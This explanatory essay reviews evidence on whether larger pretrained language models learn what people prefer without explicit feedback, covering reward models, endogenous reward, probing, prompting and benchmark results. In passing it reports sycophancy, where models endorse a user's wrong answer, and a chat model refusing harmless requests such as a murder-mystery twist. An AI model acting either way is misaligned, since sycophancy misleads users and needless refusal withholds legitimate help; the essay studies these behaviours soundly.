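# Do larger pretrained language models learn human preferences without explicit feedback?

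## What does it mean to learn preferences without feedback?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers usually train one in two phases, first on an enormous body of existing writing, and then on sample requests with good responses and on judgements of which responses are better. One hypothesis is that the first phase, at sufficient scale, already teaches a model what people find useful and helpful. If so, the later judgements mostly bring out what the model has already learned.

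In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compared how two of the company's models responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, continued with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human demonstrations and rankings, began to explain that people went to the moon.

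GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction, because on a web page the prompt could easily be one of a list of exercises, followed by another. InstructGPT may have learned something GPT-3 didn't about what makes an explanation good for a six-year-old, or it may differ only in treating a line of text as a request from someone who wants an answer. If that is the only difference, GPT-3 learned most of what it needed in pretraining, which supports the hypothesis.

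### From predicting text to answering requests

The first phase is pretraining. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable. This objective doesn't include usefulness, so a kind reply and a rude one count equally if both appear in the text. A base model has had this training but no later training on instructions or judgements.

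"Larger" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the compute spent on pretraining, which don't always increase together. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, compared seven models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. All were trained on 400 billion tokens, so they differed in parameters and compute but not in the amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model, smaller than the largest of those seven, that was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its first stage, almost fourteen times as much text.

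Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient guide to the usual order of training because its makers published every stage. After the main pretraining run comes midtraining, 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then a shorter stage that accustoms the model to long documents. The developers call the result a base model, although they deliberately put instruction data into the midtraining mix. Post-training follows, in three steps:

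1. Instruction tuning, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good responses to example requests.
2. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Olmo 3 learns from the pairs directly, by a method named direct preference optimisation. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate scoring model to the judgements and then trains the language model to earn high scores.
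3. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards the model when a program can confirm the result, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests.

For the 32-billion-parameter model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Not all developers follow this order. Some runs apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Lambert (2026) says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that by 2026 leading recipes trained many specialist models and merged them back into one.

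Post-training also now takes up a larger share of compute. OpenAI said that InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert showed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training rises from 5% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers one model's training and the second covers two companies' whole workload. Still, the differences between a base model and a current assistant can no longer be treated as the effect of a small amount of extra training.

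### Putting a number on preference

Preference training needs a way to turn choices between answers into something a program can optimise. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that people choose A is about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction because only the difference matters, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Chess Elo ratings work the same way on a different scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

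A reward model produces such scores. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. They then train it on pairs of chosen and rejected answers with the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

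In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built their reward model on a pretrained language model because scoring text requires an understanding of language. Even learning preferences from explicit feedback therefore starts with what a model learned in pretraining. They asked people to pick the best of four texts because raters could not give consistent numerical scores. Choices were noisy too, with the researchers agreeing with one another about 60% of the time on two of the tasks, compared with 25% by chance.

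A single score also oversimplifies people's preferences. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook lists four problems: preferences change during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, have many dimensions, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In most experiments on this subject, "what people prefer" means the choices particular raters made on particular pairs.

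### Four claims

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, each harder to satisfy than the one before.

The most modest claim is that a larger base model can recognise the answer people prefer. If so, agreement with human choices should rise with scale in models that have never trained on preference labels. Accuracy that stays near 50% would count against this claim, as would an increase that disappears when the paired answers are matched for length and correctness.

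No model can be expected to match human choices perfectly, because people disagree with one another. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between assistant replies, and treats that figure as the ceiling on a model's accuracy. The real ceiling may be higher. Suppose each annotator sides with the majority view on 75% of pairs, independently of the others. Two annotators will then agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a model that always picked the majority view would match an individual annotator's choice 75% of the time. The ceiling drops to 63% only if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A score of 60% is therefore respectable, but the model may still have missed a good deal of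 what people prefer.

Another claim is that a larger base model gives the preferred answer when prompted with text that makes a helpful reply the natural continuation. This claim would be supported if raters preferred the answers of the larger of two prompted models, or if the gap between prompted base models and post-trained models of the same size shrank with scale. If the gap stayed constant or widened, prompting would look like a poor substitute for post-training.

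The third claim is that a larger base model gives the preferred answer by default, with no prompt beyond the request itself. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, responded to the bare request about the moon landing with a list of further requests, which is evidence against the claim. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their human comparisons because such models were very unlikely to keep to a dialogue format. The claim would be supported if larger models answered bare requests directly more often, provided that all sizes were trained on the same text. Otherwise, a newer base model might answer simply because its developers had mixed instruction data into the training text, as with Olmo 3.

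The last and most demanding claim is that the model keeps to the preferred answer under pressure and in new situations. The pressure may come from a user who insists on a mistake, or from a harmful request worded to look innocent. If the claim is true, models keep to the preferred answer more often as they grow, including in cases unlike anything in their training text. The claim fails for a model that gives a correct answer but drops it as soon as someone asserts the opposite.

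*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers some evidence on how such lapses arise by studying why models endorse a user's wrong answer. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the study identifies an early and a late group of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Both groups were already present in the base model, which shared seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads. After post-training, the ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Because a base model has no user to please, the study gave it the wrong answer as a bare statement of fact. The result suggests that a tendency to go along with whatever the text asserts comes from pretraining, and that later training can amplify it. Because the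 result concerns one model of one size, it doesn't show whether scale helps.

### What counts as explicit feedback

Explicit feedback means judgements that someone collected to train a model. Ordinary writing is also full of approval and complaint, from restaurant reviews to angry replies, and a model that learns preferences from it while predicting text has learned them without explicit feedback. The distinction is unclear in four cases.

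Forum votes are the hardest to classify. People vote on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, for their own purposes, and a vote count in a scraped page is just more text. But Askell and colleagues used the votes to pair better answers with worse ones, built similar pairs from Reddit comments and from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, and trained models on millions of these pairs. This kind of training belongs with explicit feedback because the researchers used the votes exactly as they would have used paid judgements, even though the voters never meant to train a model.

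Pretraining on a filtered corpus is closer to learning without feedback. A developer who discards low-quality pages has judged text but not a model's answers, and the model still learns only by predicting text.

A human-written prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, but it does carry information about what people want. Askell and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt with 14 invented conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. It contains no rankings of answers, so a model that performs well with it has learned without explicit feedback in the strict sense. That performance supports the claim about prompted answers but has no bearing on the claim about default answers.

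Much the same is true of a human-written description of the preferred behavior, such as an instruction to prefer the more honest reply. The description gives a standard, but the model has to know which replies meet it. If developers then have a model judge answers by that standard and train on its judgements, the trained model has had preference training, even though people didn't judge any individual answers.

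### Three ways to test a model

The simplest test for a base model compares probabilities. Researchers take a question and two candidate answers and check which answer the model finds more likely. Raw probability is a bad guide, since short and commonplace answers are likely after almost any question. Askell and colleagues therefore scored each answer a to a question q by

log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. Suppose a stock phrase has a probability of 1 in 100,000 on its own and 1 in 10,000 after the question. A specific answer goes from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. The stock phrase is still a hundred times more likely, but the question has multiplied its probability by 10 and that of the specific answer by 1,000, so the specific answer wins. The model needs no ability to follow instructions for any of this. The weakness is that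 a popular mistake can also be a highly predictable response to a question. The roughly two hundred comparisons in that study have another limitation: their authors made no effort to separate good conduct from general ability, so a larger model could score better just by knowing more.

Eliciting behaviour is more direct. The model writes an answer, or states which of two answers is better, and people or another model assess the result. It is harder to get a usable answer from a base model. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how models and people describe concepts, reports that more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable with its original one-example prompt. Using three examples solved this, but the examples could influence the answers. When the researchers slanted two of them towards one category of answer, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage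 points, compared with 3 to 4 for instruction-tuned models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also gives its base model three worked examples, because base models do not reliably follow instructions without them. So some of what looks like a base model's preference may come from whoever wrote the examples.

Probing examines a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, rather than its output. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a prompt with two texts and a sentence declaring one of them better, then the same prompt with the opposite verdict. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels most of what the two prompts share. After a correction for the wording of the verdict, what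 remains should largely reflect whether the verdict fits what the model has learned. Researchers can use human labels to fit a simple classifier, or probe, to these differences, or they can use no labels and take the direction along which the differences vary most. If that direction tracks human choices, preference is a salient concept, meaning that the model represents it strongly enough for researchers to find it without labels. Both methods matched human raters better than asking the models directly, except in one label-free result. However, every model in the study had already been through post-training, so the results cannot separate what the models learned in pretraining from what they learned later.

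Galatolo and Beloucif probed base models. Their probes picked the preferred reply about 60% of the time on HH-RLHF and more than 75% of the time on another dataset, Nectar, with similar accuracy before and after post-training. To rule out memorised labels, they tested Llama 2, which was released four months before Nectar, and the probe still reached 78%. However, small instruction-tuned models failed when asked to choose the preferred reply themselves. Qwen 3 0.6B scored 49.8% on Nectar, while a probe trained on its activations with 500 labelled pairs scored 75.3%.

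So a model can contain information about which reply is better without being able to use it in an answer. But those 500 labels are themselves explicit feedback, even though they train the probe rather than the model, and a probe will use any feature that correlates with the labels, including length or a polished style. The labels in Nectar also came from GPT-4, a post-trained OpenAI model, and the probes did far worse on HH-RLHF, which people labeled.

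## How could predicting text teach a model what people want?

Pretraining only improves prediction, so it can teach a model what people want only if knowing this makes some tokens easier to predict.

What people write in reviews, messages of thanks, complaints and corrections depends partly on what they wanted, so a model that can infer this from the earlier text will predict the later text better.

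### Predicting the asker's reaction

In an invented forum thread, someone asks why their sourdough keeps coming out dense. One user might suggest dropping a spoonful of starter into water and, if it sinks, feeding it for a few more days before baking. Another might say that bread can be dense for many reasons and baking takes practice. The asker then writes back to say thanks or to ask for something more specific.

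Suppose that across many such threads 30% of replies are specific and 70% are vague, and that askers say thanks after 80% of the specific replies and 20% of the vague ones. Overall, askers say thanks after 38% of replies. The model's loss on each reaction is −log of the probability it gave to what the asker did. Its average loss is 0.66 if it has learned only the overall rate, and 0.50 if it can tell the two kinds of reply apart. Training therefore favours parameters that track which replies helped, although nobody has labelled any reply as helpful.

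Real replies vary widely, and a model rarely sees the same one twice, so memorising them won't help it much in predicting when an asker will say thanks. It needs features that carry over from one thread to another, such as whether a reply addresses the problem and whether the asker can act on it. But politeness and confidence also predict thanks. Askers often say thanks before they have tried the advice, so even a perfect predictor of thanks would partly be learning what pleases people on first reading.

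The example also suggests why scale should matter. Telling the replies apart lowers the loss by 0.16 per reaction. If such a reaction turns up once in 10,000 tokens, the average loss per token falls by only 0.000016. Spelling and grammar affect nearly every token, so a small model lowers its loss more by using its limited parameters on those. Extra parameters leave room for rarer patterns, and extra text supplies more examples of them. A model should learn to tell pleased writers from angry ones early on, and learn much later how a nervous beginner's idea of a good answer differs from an expert's. This argument supports an order of learning, but it doesn't establish how large a model has to be to reach any particular point.

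Researchers have scored replies by the probability a language model assigns to the asker's possible reactions. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, gave a dialogue model a conversation and measured the likelihood of follow-ups such as "That's not relevant." *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood* (2022) adds up the log-likelihoods of a fixed set of follow-ups. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024), the most useful single follow-up was "What are you trying to say?" Its likelihood alone picked out the preferred reply 66.6% of the time, averaged over several sets of paired replies. The model in that test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, so the result can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

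### Inferring the author

Reactions are only one kind of evidence about what people want. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues more broadly that a language model has to infer something about the author of a text to predict it well. Writers' beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the text. The model gets only the text, but the rest of a document depends on who is writing it and why.

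Andreas tested this on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. Each article had a single author, whose type was not labeled. Halfway through an article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, the network's statements matched that type's beliefs 89% of the time.

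The idea also holds for real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. The activation of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. A review is a customer's judgement of whether a product was what they wanted, so the network had learned a crude representation of human approval without explicit feedback. The network was weak by later standards and still made serious grammatical mistakes.

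*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained them further on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or unlovable, but words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The models then answered a questionnaire about other matters, such as how they explained events and what they noticed. The share of answers that matched the trained belief rose from the chance level of 16.7% to between 31% and 41%. In the Llama family, the increase was 17 percentage points at 3 billion parameters and 24 at 70 billion, although a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better than one with 9 billion.

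This is good evidence that training on reactions can teach a model about their hidden cause, but weaker evidence about pretraining, because each model learned from a few hundred reactions that all came from the same belief. When Wu and colleagues mixed in reactions from a second belief, the effect weakened. Pretraining text comes from millions of people who disagree, so a base model is more likely to learn what many kinds of people believe and want than to adopt any one outlook.

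### Reading a reward off the logits

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that any model trained to predict text already contains a reward model, which a short calculation can recover. They call the recovered reward the endogenous reward.

The calculation comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and works backwards to the reward the expert seems to be pursuing. Here the behaviour is writing. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and s′ is the text with that token added. Q(s, a) stands for the total reward a writer can expect from choosing a and then continuing well. Suppose that expert writers usually choose tokens with high Q but leave some room for variety:

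P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

The sum runs over every token b the writer could have chosen. (The full version has a temperature setting, which is 1 here.)

A language model outputs a number called a logit for each possible next token, and uses the same formula to turn the logits into probabilities. Finding the Q that best explains a body of expert writing is therefore the same problem as training a model to predict that writing, and the trained model's logits are a solution. In reinforcement learning terms, they are a "soft" Q-function, because the writer they describe doesn't always take the best option.

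The value of a state is a smoothed maximum over the options available there:

V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) includes the reward for the current token and the value of everything that follows, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). Rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

This calculation needs no preference labels or further training, but it makes a large assumption that the people who wrote the training text were near-optimal at pursuing the reward in question. That is reasonable for a collection of careful expert answers. Web text also includes spam, bad advice and posts by people who mainly want to win an argument. The calculation would still return a reward that explains their writing, but it might not be a reward that readers value.

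The paper's guarantee is also weak for long responses. Li and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities implied by their reward differ from the true ones by at most Hε/2. H is the length of the response in tokens, and ε is the largest gap, for any token in any context, between the log-probabilities of the model and of the expert writers. For a 500-token response and a gap of just 0.01, the bound is 2.5, which rules nothing out because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Small worst-case gaps are hard to achieve. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model has to generalise to texts it has never encountered.

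### Rewarded, or only likely?

There is a more basic problem. The model's log-probability for a token is log P(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the reward can also be written as

r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Over a whole response, the V(s′) of each token cancels the V(s) of the next one, which leaves

total reward = log P(response | prompt) + V(prompt) − V(end)

V(prompt) is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the paper fixes the value at the end, so ranking responses by total reward is the same as ranking them by probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that responses that are common in the training data will get a higher reward.

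The sourdough forum shows how inferring preferences from a model's probabilities can go wrong. If we treat each reply as a single step, a model that has learned the forum perfectly gives the specific reply a probability of 0.3 and the vague one 0.7. Their log-probabilities are −1.20 and −0.36, so the vague reply's is higher by 0.85. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(0.85) is 0.70, which means that 70% of people should prefer the vague reply. But 70% is just the share of replies that were vague, so the calculation measures how often people write an answer, not how often they prefer it.

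The same model has also learned that askers are four times as likely to say thanks for the specific reply. But those thanks come after the reply, and the endogenous reward depends only on the reply and the text before it. So the formal argument leaves out the evidence that made the informal argument plausible.

Adding up log-probabilities also penalises length. Ten tokens with a probability of 50% each score −6.9, while a hundred tokens with a probability of 80% each score −22.3. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight in their experiments, reasoning that earlier tokens influence later ones. On one benchmark, each token counted 7% less than the one before, down to a floor of 3% of the first token's weight, reached after about 50 tokens. With unequal weights the V terms no longer cancel, so the scores in the experiments are related to log-probability but not identical to it.

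Experiments with the endogenous reward gave mixed results. Two studies applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with asking the same model whether an answer was good and taking the probability of "yes". One used RM-Bench, a set of paired answers on chat, maths, code and safety. The other, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), tests whether a reward model can adapt to requests for different styles of answer. Li also worked on the endogenous reward.

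| Method | RM-Bench accuracy | RMGAP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 70.2% | 61.3% |
| Asking the same model | 64.6% | 66.8% |
| Best trained reward model in the study | 70.1% | 70.0% |

On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward matched the best reward model trained on preference data, mostly because it scored 84.7% on chat. It scored only 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code, where a fluent answer can easily be wrong. On RMGAP, it did worse than both alternatives. It picked the best of four answers 37% of the time, compared with 49% for the strongest trained reward model and 25% by chance.

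Neither column provides much evidence about pretraining, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a post-trained model. Preference training makes preferred answers more probable, so a reward based on probability may recover preferences the model learned from that training. A fairer test of the hypothesis would be to run the same calculation on base models of several sizes.

Li and colleagues did use a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in one experiment. They trained it by reinforcement learning, using its endogenous reward instead of human judgements, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the example they give, the original model drifts into irrelevant Python code, while the retrained one gives a short, clear solution. So at least part of the gain may come from the model rambling less.

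Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, object that this reward measures how likely a piece of reasoning is, not whether it is sound. On the MATH benchmark with a 72-billion-parameter model, the endogenous reward raised the success rate from 46.2% to 53.9%. Their own method reached 65.2% by adding a signal tied to correctness. It generated many solutions, kept those that passed a check, and rewarded reasoning that agreed with them.

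### When likely text is good text

The endogenous reward measures how likely text is, but likely text is not always good. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) tested the relationship in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, using the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model. They collected 100 passages that ranged from very unlikely to very likely under the model and had 146 crowdworkers rate their quality. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For a passage of 30 tokens, the length used in the study's main experiments, −58 is a probability of roughly 14% per token.

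The study includes examples from either side of the peak. One prompt was the opening of a news story about the Atlanta Falcons' unbeaten start to the 2015 season. A continuation with a log-probability of −74 read like normal sports reporting, while one at −14 finished the sentence and then repeated the opening of the story. For a different prompt, a continuation at −229 was gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call the decline in quality at the highest log-probabilities the likelihood trap.

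Later papers report similar results. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) used log-probability to separate right from wrong answers to maths and common-sense questions. Raising the threshold for counting an answer as right helped up to −2.5, made little difference between −2.5 and −1.0, and did harm above −1.0. Some of that harm is inevitable because a strict threshold also rejects right answers, but the paper still recommends using probability to discard bad answers rather than as a quantity to maximise. For models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) presents a formal argument and experiments in which probability is negatively correlated with quality, usually measured by a reward model's score.

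The trap matters little for a model that simply samples from its predictions. Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples were more likely than the text at the peak. The trap matters more in reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever scores highest. Li and colleagues prove that training on the endogenous reward should limit the build-up of errors over a long response, so that the worst-case shortfall grows with the response's length and not with its square. But the total reward is the log-probability plus a constant, so the response that maximises it is the single most likely one. That response would also be the best one if the training text were near-optimal, but for GPT-2 it would probably be repetitive. The maths experiment may have avoided this because it included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The researchers also warn that a model could reward itself for false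 or harmful outputs that fit the patterns it has learned.

### Many preferences at once

Likelihood is a poor measure of what people want partly because it depends heavily on context. Li and colleagues gave one model four instructions, each describing what people in a particular field look for in an answer. With the instruction for academia, the endogenous reward scored the answer preferred in academia higher 76.9% of the time. With the instruction for entertainment, it did so for only 30.4% of the same academic pairs, well below chance. The model was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so some of this sensitivity to instructions came from post-training.

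Andreas describes the same pattern with prompts that contain no judgements of answers. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, a model given a standard prompt answered truthfully about 38% of the time. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Andreas argues that a language model as a whole has no beliefs or goals of its own, although it can imitate particular authors who do.

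If the prediction argument is right, a larger base model should contain more information about what different people want, including people who want incompatible things, but training it to predict text does not train it to serve any of them. In the sourdough forum, a perfect predictor given only the question will produce the specific reply 30% of the time, because that is how often people gave it. The figure rises to 63% if the context makes clear that the asker will end up saying thanks, and falls to 10% if the context points to a disappointed asker.

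## How well do larger base models act as assistants when they are only prompted?

In the sourdough forum, context that suggested the asker was satisfied made the specific reply about twice as likely. A prompt can supply such context without further training, so prompting is the most direct way to test whether pretraining can produce a usable assistant.

### A prompt of fourteen conversations

In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested this on their models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They wrote about 200 comparisons, each with a request and two possible replies, and counted how often a model scored the better reply higher. About fifty comparisons each covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH), their three proposed criteria for a good assistant, and the rest covered other behaviour. They tested the models with and without the prompt of 14 invented conversations,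 which was written before the comparisons.

The score was log [P(a | q) / P(a)], which measures how much a question raises an answer's log-probability. It is most useful when the two replies differ in length. Suppose the worse reply is a 4-token brush-off with a log-probability of −8 after the question, and the better one is a 60-token explanation with a log-probability of −120. Total probability favours the brush-off because every extra token lowers the total. Averaging over tokens, the more usual remedy, gives −2 for both. If the log-probabilities without the question were −10 and −150, the question would have raised the first by 2 and the second by 30, so the explanation would score higher. The choice of score significantly affected the results. The log-ratio score may also favour long replies, since each relevant token can add a little to it.

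Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt, as expected, since the comparisons test general ability as well as good conduct. The prompt raised the scores and made them rise faster with model size. Harmlessness improved too, although none of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. Askell and colleagues weren't surprised, because larger models learn better from context and so can better recognise what kind of assistant a prompt implies.

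The models scored best on honesty even though they made things up when people talked to them, evidently because picking the more honest of two finished replies is easier than writing an honest one.

The prompt didn't always help small models. On two tests of writing Python functions, it lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. These tests used versions of the models with extra training on code.

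### What raters preferred

For the human test, contractors asked for help with any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw two models' replies and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Every model either had a prompt or had been trained based on one. The researchers shuffled the order of the replies and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that contractors couldn't tell from speed which was larger. They collected about 6,000 comparisons and converted the win rates into Elo scores.

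Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters. Within this range, each model had three to five times as many parameters as the next smaller one and beat it in 60% to 66% of comparisons. Elo then levelled off, with the 52-billion-parameter model beating the 13-billion-parameter one in 55% of comparisons. Against the smallest model, the 52-billion-parameter model won 84% of comparisons, slightly fewer than the 13-billion-parameter model's 87%.

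Askell and colleagues didn't believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the raters, who worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk with only simple instructions and had an incentive to finish quickly. That is plausible, because hurried raters miss subtle errors. But the results would look the same if the extra parameters had stopped helping with the kinds of task that contractors thought of.

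Most of the prompt could be removed with little loss. A version with only one example conversation won 44% of comparisons against the full prompt at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion. A larger model may need a shorter prompt to write as an assistant.

The test supports the claim about prompted answers, at least for models with up to 13 billion parameters. It didn't include a model trained on human preferences, so it can't show how far prompting falls short of that training.

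### Training the prompt into the model

A long prompt takes up space and computing time with every request. To avoid this, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the prompted model assigns 80% probability to an answer and 20% to a further question, and the model in training assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

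Ordinary training on the text of a prompt has a different effect from context distillation. Suppose the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has just read the list predicts 64 next. Context distillation trains the model to make that prediction without the list in its context, whereas ordinary training on the list teaches it to count but not to begin a new text with 64.

The researchers ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model over a mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions and stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position. They then trained models of every size to match those probabilities. The smaller distilled models therefore learned partly from a larger one, so their results don't show what they had learned in their own pretraining. The distilled versions of the two largest models each won 46% of comparisons with their prompted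 originals.

A distilled model gives helpful answers by default, and nobody has to judge any answers to train it. But it is no longer a base model, so it doesn't support the claim that scale alone makes models helpful by default. Developers still use newer forms of the technique. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the model being trained writes its own responses without the prompt and learns to match a prompted teacher's probabilities on them. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) uses distillation to add new knowledge.

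### Three examples and a system prompt

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had a post-trained model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely next token. For each token, they gave the base model the same request and the answer up to that point, then checked where it ranked the post-trained model's choice. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that choice first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

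The words that carried facts usually matched. Most disagreements involved words of style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", and disagreements became rarer as an answer went on.

These figures overstate how similar the two models are. The base model was always given the post-trained model's answer up to that point, so it never had to start a good reply on its own. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and one of those may be the "cannot" that changes the answer from compliance to refusal.

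If post-training mostly changes style, a prompt might supply that style instead. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens containing general instructions (a system prompt) and three example requests with answers. One example asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a refusal that offers sympathy and suggests alternatives. The 2021 prompt did not demonstrate a refusal. GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary requests on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored answers to 200 harmful requests for safety.

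| Model | Base, no examples | Base with URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompted Llama model did worse than its chat version at 7 billion parameters but better at 70 billion, as the hypothesis would predict. But the lead at 70 billion is small, and it may be partly due to the chat model refusing harmless requests, such as one for a twist in a murder mystery.

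The bigger difficulty is that much of the information about which style people prefer came from the prompt, and indirectly from explicit feedback given to another model. Lin and colleagues modelled their example answers on ChatGPT's, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary. They suggest that ChatGPT writes lists because its reward model learned from human feedback that people like them. The base model could produce this style when prompted, but with plainly written examples and no system prompt, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18.

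### Does the gap close with size?

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on a harder benchmark, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. They used URIAL to prompt nine base models and compared them with their post-trained versions. On the first turn, URIAL scored higher only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had also used. On the second turn, it scored lower for all nine models. GPT-4-Base, the pretrained version of GPT-4, scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the post-trained GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

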